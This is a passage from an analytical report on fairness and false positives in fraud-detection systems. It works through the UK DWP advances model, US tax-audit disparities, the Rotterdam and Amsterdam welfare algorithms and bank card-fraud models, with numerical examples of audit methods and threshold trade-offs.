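DWP does not publish h, but the fraction is at least 1. By these estimates, wrongful referrals were therefore at least 2.27 times as frequent among non-UK nationals. At a hit rate of 20%, the ratio would be 2.29. If fraud is uncommon in both groups, the false positive rates would differ by almost the same ratio.

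An outcome test cannot detect this burden because it checks only whether a referral is equally strong evidence in both groups. If fraud was about twice as common among requests from non-UK nationals, an accurate model could produce the same figures. DWP stresses that this would not mean foreigners are more dishonest, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. That is a fair point, but honest people whose circumstances match the ones fraudsters claim still get the extra checks.

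#### A model that does not use nationality

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into complaints about the model. According to its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA saw classified information from DWP and was assured that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor. It concluded that the EU citizens it protects were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

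Outsiders cannot check the classified information. Even if the model does not use nationality, it can refer foreigners more often, just as the bank in the travel example flagged one group more often without knowing who belonged to it. But the watchdog could be right about EU citizens, because DWP's ratio of 2.27 covers all foreign nationals and the gap may come mainly from people outside the EU. DWP would have to publish separate figures for EU and non-EU nationals to settle this.

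The extra burden may be small for many people. DWP found that when an employee approved a referred request, the median delay was one day. But the median does not show how long the longest delays were, and people ask for advances because they need money quickly.

#### DWP's own test of fairness

DWP instead considers a result good if the two ratios move in the same direction, so that a group with more referrals also has a higher hit rate. The result for non-UK nationals is inconsistent by that standard. DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

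The same standard makes the model's results for couples look better than they are. DWP calls these results good because couples had both fewer referrals and a lower hit rate than single claimants. But a referred couple was only 24% as likely to be committing fraud as a referred single claimant, which would be one of the worst results in the table under an outcome test. If the hit rate was 20% for single claimants, it was under 5% for couples, and couples would have had almost as many wrongful referrals per request as single claimants, even though the model referred them 17% less often.

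### What counts as a correct referral

These comparisons depend on DWP's definition of a correct referral, which is one where the employee refuses the advance. That refusal may be a mistake, so unfair refusals can make an unfair model look accurate.

Suppose the model refers 1,000 requests from UK nationals, of which 200 are fraudulent, and 1,000 from foreign nationals, of which 150 are. Employees refuse every fraudulent request. They also refuse 50 honest requests from foreign nationals, perhaps because they find foreign documents harder to check. The recorded hit rate is then 20% in both groups, so the outcome test shows no disparity.

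DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a government register of algorithms, reports that the employees who make these decisions do not see the risk score and are not told that the model made the referral. This should stop them from refusing a request simply because of a high score, but it does not stop them from being more suspicious of certain documents or claimants. To check for this, an auditor could have a second team decide a sample of the same requests with names and nationalities hidden, as far as the evidence allows, and compare the two teams' refusals.

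### Why hit rates can mislead

Even if every label were correct, a hit rate could mislead because it averages all flagged cases, from those barely above the threshold to those that are almost certainly fraud. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects false positive rates.

Suppose a benefit agency flags claims in Ashford and Bolton if their risk of fraud is at least 10%, but flags claims in Carlisle at 5%. All the risk estimates are accurate.

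| Town | Claims flagged | Frauds found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | 100 at 60% risk, 100 at 12% | 72 | 36% |
| Bolton | 200 at 12% risk | 24 | 12% |
| Carlisle | 100 at 66% risk, 100 at 6% | 72 | 36% |

The agency applied the same standard to Bolton and Ashford. Bolton's hit rate is much lower only because it has no very risky claims to raise the average. Carlisle has the same hit rate as Ashford, although the agency flagged 100 people in Carlisle whom it would not have flagged in Ashford. An auditor relying on an outcome test would wrongly conclude that the agency was biased against Bolton and would miss its harsher treatment of Carlisle.

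An auditor with access to the scores can avoid much of this problem by comparing only cases just above the threshold. DWP's model gives each request a probability of fraud, so DWP could check what share of the requests just above the referral threshold were fraudulent in each group. If that share were much lower for people aged 55 to 65, the model would be overestimating their risk.

Few cases lie close to the threshold, so hit rates measured there are imprecise. If a group has 200 such cases and a hit rate of 10%, the margin of error from chance alone is about four percentage points. Researchers without the scores can try to use search and hit rates to infer how risk is distributed, but their answer depends on the assumptions in their statistical model.

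### What a control group adds

A control group of randomly chosen cases reveals fraud that the system missed and gives an estimate of the base rate. With a base rate for each group, an auditor can calculate the false positive rate directly:

FPR = referral rate × (1 − hit rate) / (1 − base rate)

DWP sends its employees a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. The sample helps DWP measure missed fraud, and it means employees cannot assume that every case they receive is suspicious. DWP also combines the sample with an equal proportion of randomly chosen high-risk requests and compares this combined group with the model's referrals. From this comparison, DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection.

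If half of the comparison sample is high-risk, its fraud rate must be at least half the hit rate of the model's referrals, apart from chance. The model could then look at most twice as effective as the sample. The reported gain of 2.9 is possible only if DWP gave the low-risk cases more weight, to reflect how common they are among all requests. This would be the right correction, but DWP does not describe it, and nobody outside DWP can reproduce the result without the weights.

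A gain of 2.9 can still leave most referrals wrong. DWP estimates that fraud and error made up at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances in 2024-25, or 7.5%. If the share of requests that were fraudulent was also no more than 7.5%, that gain would mean a hit rate of at most about 22%. This figure is rough because the 7.5% is a share of money paid, not of requests received. DWP could replace it with an actual hit rate by publishing the number of referrals and refusals.

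The control group could also help DWP measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that it had no formal random programme to measure this share and inferred it from wider statistics. A properly weighted control group would give a direct estimate, though with few frauds in the sample it might be too imprecise to compare small groups.

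### The dispute over the model and its successor

Schofield also said that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that employees then rejected. Trendall calculates that this is about 2,300 rejections a year, or less than 0.2% of the advances that DWP pays. DWP did not tell the publication whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

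Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. DWP replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always made the final decision. Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly, which may be true but does not show how much the model contributed. Estimated annual losses from advances fraud fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021-22 to between zero and £60 million in 2024-25, but those ranges overlap.

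Big Brother Watch, a British privacy campaign group, goes further in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, accusing the model of "consistent, statistically significant bias". It cites internal DWP documents showing disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. Statistical significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap. The low hit rates for older people and couples are better evidence that the model works badly for some groups.

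DWP had promised to assess the model's effectiveness. It sent the assessment to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in July 2026, and the committee published it in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, such as age, disability or race. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The answer depends on a narrow reading of the question, because the advances model refers requests for payment to employees who check them for fraud.

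DWP is now testing a second model, which helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. Millions of people are due to go through these Targeted Case Reviews in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 claimants.

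DWP could use the live test to collect better evidence than it has for advances. It could choose some reviews with the model and others at random, give both sets to the same staff, and record how long each review took and whether it found fraud, an honest mistake or nothing. It would also need to collect data on protected characteristics before the test ended.

### Random audits of American taxpayers

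The US Internal Revenue Service has long audited some tax returns at random to learn how much tax people fail to report. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used these audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) to investigate why the agency audited Black taxpayers more often than others.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. A surname common among Black Americans raises the probability, and so does an address in a mostly Black area.

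They then used these probabilities in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate a disparity because it credits some Black taxpayers' audits to the other group. The second method fits a straight line through audit rates at different probabilities and reads off the rates at 0% and 100%, which tends to overstate the disparity. The true figure lies between the two results if two conditions hold:

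- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face at least as many audits on average.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, audits become more common, or at least no rarer, as the estimated probability rises.

The researchers checked these conditions using voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although its selection methods did not use race.

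Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. If the IRS had looked for the largest amounts of unreported tax, it would not have audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate. The disparity grew when the simulated rules were designed to avoid audits that found nothing, to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unreported tax, or to limit the number of complicated returns audited.

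An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits selects the returns most likely to contain an error. Suppose one return has an 80% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 30% chance of a $10,000 error. The agency would choose the first, although auditing the second would recover $3,000 on average instead of $800. It then audits more people with small, easily proved errors and fewer people with business income that is harder to check. Adjusting the model to treat race differently would not address the cause, which is the agency's choice of what to look for.

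Random audits made this analysis possible because they largely avoid the problem of selective labels. But they burden people the agency has no reason to suspect, and auditors can still miss cash income that left no record. The main finding is also about how often people were audited. Since some of the extra audits found real errors, it doesn't show how often people were wrongly audited.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own early research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest.

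### Testing the model itself in Rotterdam

Outsiders who obtain a model can test it directly. In *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the magazine WIRED and Lighthouse Reports examined a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used until 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Reporters obtained the model and its training data, so they could see how it turned 315 pieces of information into a score.

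In one audit, investigators changed individual details in a person's profile and kept the rest the same. Being a woman, having children and struggling with Dutch could each raise the risk score. They also compared complete profiles, such as those of a single mother and a migrant worker. Comparing complete profiles mattered because the model consisted of hundreds of decision trees, in which the effect of one answer can depend on many others.

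Changing one input to a model while holding the others fixed can reveal an entangled feature or a proxy that summary statistics would hide. For example, someone who speaks little Dutch may misunderstand a form and receive too much money, but many others with the same difficulty fill it in correctly. By changing only the language score, a tester can see how much the difficulty itself adds to a person's risk score.

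But changing one fact at a time can create profiles that few real people have. If a tester changes a claimant's sex but leaves her work history, household and childcare duties the same, the test will miss any bias that works through those other features. A higher score also matters only if it moves someone above the cutoff for investigation. An auditor should therefore also run the model on the real population and count how many people in each group it would select.

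Even that cannot show how many of the selected people were honest, because Rotterdam's training data recorded only the results of past investigations. The reporters had much better evidence of what the model treated as suspicious than of whether the suspicion was justified.

Nobody outside DWP can test the advances model this way. DWP withholds the model's name, structure and training data from the register entry under an exemption for preventing crime. It has reason to be careful, because a fraudster with a copy of the model could try different answers until one produced a low score. But DWP could let an independent auditor run tests on its premises and publish the results without the model.

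### Testing models on public data

Researchers who cannot get a bank's model can build their own from public data. Kamalaruban and colleagues did this in 2024 with synthetic payments, because real card data are confidential. They describe their paper as the first audit of algorithmic bias in transaction fraud models.

The researchers showed that the choice of measure could hide bias. Since fraud is rare, false positive rates are tiny. If a model flags 0.1% of one group's honest payments and 0.3% of another's, the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, but the second group's honest payments are flagged three times as often. With some measures, the researchers found significant bias only after adjusting for the rarity of fraud. They found unequal treatment in both wrongly flagged payments and missed fraud.

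The program that generated the payments also determined how the groups differed, so the bias may be larger or smaller at a real bank. The results also may not apply to newer models, such as the one Visa's researchers trained on real payments.

A better use of synthetic data is to test the audit methods. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) provides artificial bank account applications generated from real ones, including versions with deliberately planted biases, such as a higher fraud rate in one age group. An auditor can check whether a method finds these known biases before relying on it at a bank, where any biases are unknown.

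### When the data on groups are missing

DWP could test the advances model for only one protected characteristic, age, because it can calculate that from a date of birth. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the others. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people give usable answers, and fewer than 70% of those the model referred did so. The threshold is sensible, because people who expect discrimination may be less likely to answer. But Amnesty International, in evidence quoted by Trendall, argued that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

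DWP used nationality, couple status and reported illness to learn more about the model, but it warns that these cannot stand in for race, marriage or disability. It also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race. Because age was the only protected characteristic it tested, DWP could not look at combinations of characteristics either. A gap between age groups might come mostly from, say, disabled people in one of them.

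An agency can fill some of these gaps without building its own database of race or religion. It can estimate these characteristics from names and addresses, as the American researchers did, though this works badly for groups whose names and neighbourhoods are not distinctive. It can also ask a national statistics office to match the list of flagged people to the office's own records and return only group totals, as the auditors of the Dutch student grant checks did. Cryptographic methods let two organisations calculate such totals without either seeing the other's records.

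People can also give answers that are deliberately unreliable. In a method called randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin. On heads, she says truthfully whether she belongs to a minority. On tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the auditor can work out the group's real share:

true share = (share answering "yes" − 0.25) / 0.5

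Suppose 40% of wrongly flagged people answer "yes", compared with 32.5% of all honest people. The minority then makes up 30% of the people wrongly flagged but only 15% of honest people, so its false positive rate is twice the average. Because the method protects privacy, the auditor needs more than four times as many people to estimate the 30% as precisely as with direct answers. People can still refuse to answer, and the method does not reveal who was honest.

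### When the company chooses the sample

A company can pass an audit without changing its system if it chooses which records the auditor sees. Suppose a bank wrongly flags 6% of honest customers in one group and 2% in another. It gives the auditor the records of 1,000 honest customers from each group. A random sample from the first group would contain about 60 flagged customers, but the bank includes only 20. Every record is real, but both groups appear to have a false positive rate of about 2%.

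A company can mislead an auditor by leaving some flagged customers out of the sample it provides and including similar customers who were not flagged. Checking whether the customers in the sample look typical may not reveal this. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020), Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara developed a method for selecting a sample that appears fair while staying as close as possible to the full data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), by Lafargue and colleagues, shows how a company could slightly alter a dataset to pass a fairness test while statistical checks find little wrong. Both papers show that such cheating is possible, but not how often companies do it.

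The best defence is for the auditor to draw the sample from the full database. If that is impossible, the company can first provide a numbered list of all its cases without their contents, and the auditor can then pick numbers at random. The auditor should also compare the results with totals that are harder for the company to alter, such as the number of cards it blocked that month. In the example, if the bank blocked three times as many cards in the first group as its sample implies, it would have to explain the difference.

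## Can false positives be cut without letting more fraud through?

The simplest way to cut false positives is to raise the threshold for flagging, which usually lets more fraud through. The card fraud model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be. Its developers chose a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate near 0.15%. In the test, 86% of the 1,331 payments it flagged were fraudulent, a very high hit rate, but it missed 2,923 of the 4,064 frauds (72%). Fraud was also unusually common in the test data, at 3.4% of payments. If the fraud rate had been 0.1%, with the same error rates, only about 14% of the flags would have been correct.

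A bank can do better if it learns to separate honest payments from fraud more accurately, or if it makes each flag less harmful.

### Adding bookings to the travel example

The bank in the travel example flagged every foreign payment. Suppose it can now see whether the cardholder has booked a flight or hotel in the country of the payment, and flags only foreign payments with no visible booking. A booking shows for 80% of honest foreign payments. It also shows for 5% of fraudulent ones, because thieves sometimes copy a card while its owner is travelling.

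| | Flag every foreign payment | Flag only if no booking shows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments flagged | 29,970 | 5,994 |
| Frauds caught | 600 | 570 |
| Hit rate | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| False positive rate, group A | 12% | 2.4% |
| False positive rate, group B | 2% | 0.4% |

The new rule misses 30 more frauds but raises about 24,000 fewer flags, so the bank can flag some other payments instead. If it also flagged the 1,000 most suspicious domestic payments and 3% of those were fraudulent, it would again catch 600 frauds, with about 7,600 flags instead of 30,570.

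The gap between the groups' false positive rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, which benefits group A. The ratio between the rates stays at six because the booking check clears the same share of honest foreign payments in both groups, so an auditor who looked only at the ratio would see no improvement.

The ratio gets worse if the bank can see fewer of group A's bookings. Members of this group may drive across the border, stay with relatives or let a cousin buy the tickets. If the bank can see a booking for only half of group A's honest foreign payments, the group's false positive rate is 6%, 15 times group B's 0.4%. Group A is still better off than under the old rule, but its share of the false positives has risen from 40% to 63%.

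### What a card's history adds

A bank can put a payment in context using the card's history, which it already has, without needing travel bookings. Wedge and colleagues tested this in 2017 with data from the Spanish bank BBVA. Their software built features by combining simple operations. For example, it took the hour of each past payment and then averaged the hours for each card, so a payment at 4 a.m. stood out on a card normally used at lunchtime.

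The researchers compared their model with BBVA's existing system on 1.852 million payments they had not used in training. They set the threshold to catch at least 89% of frauds, first by number and then with each payment's fraud probability multiplied by its amount.

| System | False positives | Missed frauds | Value of missed frauds | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
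| New model, unweighted | 53,592 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The version weighted by amount had 54% fewer false positives than BBVA's system and missed about as many frauds. The unweighted version had far fewer false positives than either, but the frauds it missed averaged €122, compared with €26 for BBVA's system. Weighting fixed this, but it also makes the model more likely to flag an honest customer who is buying something expensive.

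All the test payments came from cards that had suffered fraud at some point, and about 2.3% of the payments on such cards were fraudulent. On ordinary card traffic, where fraud is much rarer, the hit rate would be lower. The experiment still shows that using a card's history can remove many false positives without letting more fraud through.

### Newer transaction models

Payment companies now train much larger models on whole sequences of transactions. The best recent evidence comes from a live trial at the payment company Ant International. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines the histories of the user, card and device with details of the payment and links between users. From June to October 2026, the company randomly divided payments between this model and two models already in use, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network.

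For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without intervening, so the company could learn what happened to payments that a model would have stopped, which largely avoids the problem of selective labels. The 0.5% of payments that each model scored as riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud for the new model, 16.5% for the neural network and 7.4% for the boosted trees. The models then made real decisions, and chargeback losses, as a share of the money paid, were 28% lower with the new model than with the boosted trees.

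But the company kept interventions fixed at 0.5% of payments, so most of the gain was in catching more fraud. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent and each model flags 5,000.

| | Boosted trees | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 74 | 298 |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,926 | 4,702 |

The new model catches four times as much fraud, but honest customers get only 4.5% fewer flags. The company could instead have used the better ranking to flag fewer people. Whether customers benefit from a better model therefore depends on how the company sets the threshold.

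*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the banking models from the financial company Revolut. Compared with an earlier model built for the same fraud task, the largest version raised the hit rate by 16.7% and the number of frauds caught by 64.7%. These are relative changes, because Revolut keeps the actual figures secret. The number of honest customers flagged may still have risen. If the old hit rate was 20%, the new one is 23.3%, and the new model produces 35% more false positives. The number of false positives would have fallen only if the old hit rate was above about 64%.

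The same paper gives good evidence that context helps. Giving the smallest model information about the account, such as its age and type, raised the hit rate by 47% and the number of frauds caught by 86%. In an offline test by Han and colleagues, transaction history mattered most. Without it, the share of fraud their model caught within the same 0.5% budget fell from 10.1% to 1.8%.

Other company results are harder to use. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Visa model was 111% better than the deployed system at detecting abnormal behaviour. The comparison used past data and an undisclosed measure, so nobody outside Visa can tell from that figure whether the model would flag fewer honest people.

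Using more account history helps new customers less, because they have little of it. Criminals can also create a history. Han and colleagues describe "account nurturing", in which fraudsters make routine-looking payments for a while before they misuse the account. If a bank places more trust in long histories, some criminals will adopt this tactic, and honest new customers will still look suspicious.

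### Deleting fields and constraining the model

If a system flags one group too often, deleting the field that records the group usually leaves much of the disparity in place, because other fields still act as proxies for group membership. Deleting those too would remove useful evidence of fraud.

A bank could instead record the group and set a separate threshold for each one to make the false positive rates match. After the booking check, the rates are 2.4% in group A and 0.4% in group B. The bank has no other information about these payments, so it could bring group A down to 0.4% only by flagging one in six of its suspicious payments at random. The number of honest payments flagged in group A would fall from about 2,400 to 400, but the number of frauds caught there would fall from 57 out of 100 to about 10. A model with finer scores would miss fewer frauds, because it could drop the least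 suspicious payments first. The bank could also equalise the rates by flagging 18,000 more honest payments in group B, but this would not reduce the false positives in group A.

Engineers can also build the constraint into training, so that the model looks for a way of catching fraud that treats the groups more equally. In a simple version, the training program minimises:

missed fraud + λ × |FPR(A) − FPR(B)|

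Engineers use the number λ to set how much missed fraud they will accept to close the gap. When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training, and they can raise λ until the gap is small enough. The program needs each person's group during training, but the finished model need not use it.

*FairGBM* (2022) trains boosted decision trees under constraints of this kind. One test used eight months of applications for online accounts at a large European bank. The model was allowed to wrongly block at most 5% of honest applicants and had to balance false positive rates between age groups. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) pursues the same goal by searching through many model types and settings. It measures fairness by dividing the lowest group's false positive rate by the highest group's, so 1 means the rates are equal. The travel example scores 0.17 on this measure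 both before and after the booking check.

The 5% ceiling still allows many wrongful refusals because fraud is rare. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) describes similar data in which about 1% of applications are fraudulent. Of 100,000 such applications, 99,000 would be honest, and the bank could wrongly refuse 4,950 of them without exceeding the ceiling. If it refused that many, only about 17% of its refusals would be correct, even if it caught all 1,000 fraudulent applications.

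All three papers link the ceiling on false positives to the bank's wish to keep customers. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* also notes that the European Union treats having a bank account as a basic right, which is a reason for a lower ceiling. A model that wrongly refuses 5% of both young and old applicants treats the two groups equally, but it still denies accounts to thousands of honest people.

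### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam combined several of these remedies in Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that it began designing in 2019. Caseworkers already sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

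The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, also lists information about income and housing. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can be proxies. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to the score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

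#### What the first test found

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
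| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Hit rate | 66.7% | 60.4% |

The model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. An outcome test would have missed the problem for non-Dutch applicants, because their hit rate was slightly higher than that of Dutch applicants.

The city decided to equalise the second measure in the table, so that the same share of each group would be investigated needlessly. That share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who have done nothing wrong. In these figures, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants had done nothing that warranted an investigation. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants investigated needlessly to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for honest non-Dutch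 applicants, compared with 26% for honest Dutch applicants.

Even those base rates depended on investigators' judgement. The city admitted that its staff had room for interpretation when labelling a case as worth investigating. If they had been harsher towards foreigners, the data would exaggerate how often foreigners' applications contained errors.

#### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom staff judged worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom they did. The model will learn to treat any proxy for a non-Western nationality as a warning sign. An engineer can prevent this with weights:

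| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |

Nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. Amsterdam changed the weights in the same directions, and the two groups' shares of wrongly flagged people became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

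The change also substantially widened the gap in hit rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

#### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real investigations. It flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no more effective than caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

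The model probably flagged too many people because of the data it was trained on. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants unless someone corrects for the difference, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias.

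The reversal is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, the correction may have fitted chance patterns in the old data, or chance may have affected the pilot's results. If the model had wrongly flagged 78 of 800 women and 64 of 800 men, the women's rate would have been 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large bias, but it is too small to measure a moderate one reliably.

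In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

#### Whether Amsterdam should have continued

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no technical change could make it acceptable. He argued that correcting a bias against migrants could still leave one against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Before the pilot, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had objected that checking every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

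Given the pilot's results, the city was right to stop using the model, which led to more investigations without finding errors more accurately. But the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in its earlier test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that this was also a choice with a known bias. The city could have kept testing the model without exposing applicants to its mistakes by having it score new applications in the background while caseworkers made the decisions.

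### Milder actions

A less accurate system can do less harm than a more accurate one if its flags have milder consequences. A European bank described in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) blocks some suspicious card payments automatically and sends others to an analyst, depending on the model's confidence and the amount. A bank can also text the cardholder and wait for a reply before refusing a payment.

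Suppose the bank in the travel example does this, 90% of honest customers confirm in time, and 5% of thieves also confirm because they control the customer's phone.

| Rule | Honest customers asked | Honest payments refused | Frauds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every foreign payment | 0 | 29,970 | 600 |
| Refuse if no booking shows | 0 | 5,994 | 570 |
| Ask about every foreign payment | 29,970 | 2,997 | 570 |
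| Ask if no booking shows | 5,994 | About 600 | About 540 |

Messaging customers to confirm every foreign payment stops as much fraud as the booking check and refuses half as many honest payments, without using booking data. But it interrupts nearly 30,000 honest customers. Combining the two methods causes the fewest refusals but lets the most fraud through. The right choice depends on how annoying the messages are and how often people miss them. Messages also offer little protection when a criminal has tricked the customer into making the payment, because the customer will confirm it.

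A bank that cannot wait for an answer can hold one payment and leave the rest of the account open. Wells Fargo eventually did this when it was enough to prevent further fraud. Benefit agencies usually have time to ask questions before they suspend anything. They may also settle the matter from their own records, as HMRC did with its payroll check.

### What a false positive should cost

An organisation that knows the cost of each kind of mistake can calculate its threshold. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank lets a fraud through, and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. The bank should refuse the payment if the expected loss from approving it is greater than the expected cost of refusing it:

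p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L)

| Payment | Threshold if C is €1 | If C is €10 | If C is €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 dinner | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| €2,000 laptop | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

If refusing a customer costs the bank €1, it should refuse a card payment for dinner even when the payment is 97% likely to be legitimate. If the refusal leaves someone stranded abroad and society values that harm at €100, the bank should approve the payment unless the risk of fraud is above 67%.

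Instead of working from such costs, fraud teams may look at the hit rate for a fixed number of alerts or the fraud caught at a fixed false positive rate, as *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) notes. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) measures how much of the fraudulent money a model catches when it flags a set share of payments, such as 1%. These measures help a bank use its staff well, but they do not show whether 1% is the right share to flag.

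In the BBVA experiment, the best version of the model depends on how much each false positive is assumed to cost. Wedge and colleagues counted only the bank's lost fees, about €1.40 or less per false positive, and at that cost the version weighted by amount was the cheapest. The unweighted version missed €567,000 more fraud but produced about 80,000 fewer false positives, so it would have been the better choice if each false positive had cost more than about €7. The merchant's lost sales and the customer's wasted time could easily bring the cost above that, but the bank does not pay for them.

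The same reasoning applies to the two groups in the travel example. Stopping one fraud there justified 100 flags, so the bank should flag payments with a risk above 1%. For foreign payments with no visible booking, the risk is 12.5% in group B and 2.3% in group A, so the bank should flag both. If the bank can see bookings for only half of group A's honest foreign payments, the risk for the rest of that group's foreign payments falls to 0.94%. The bank should then stop refusing them, even though 57 of them are fraudulent. But if a text message is a tenth as burdensome as a refusal and works nearly as well, the threshold for sending one is only about 0.1%, so the bank should still send one.

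## Do human reviewers and appeals correct the mistakes?

Human review can remove many false positives, as it did when EU officials rejected about five in six passenger matches. But it did not stop HMRC from cutting off child benefit for thousands of families who were entitled to it. Agencies often respond to criticism of automated screening by saying that a human makes the decision, as HMRC did about child benefit and DWP did about advances.

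Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the output when it fits a stereotype and doubt it otherwise. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people in each of two equally sized groups, and reviewers clear 80 in one group but only 40 in the other. Review reduces the mistakes from 200 to 80, but people in the second group are three times as likely to be wrongly refused.

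### How often people defer to a machine

Researchers can measure automation bias by asking people for a judgement, showing them wrong advice and counting how many abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%. At that rate, doctors who would otherwise be wrong 20% of the time would be wrong about 25% of the time when given wrong advice.

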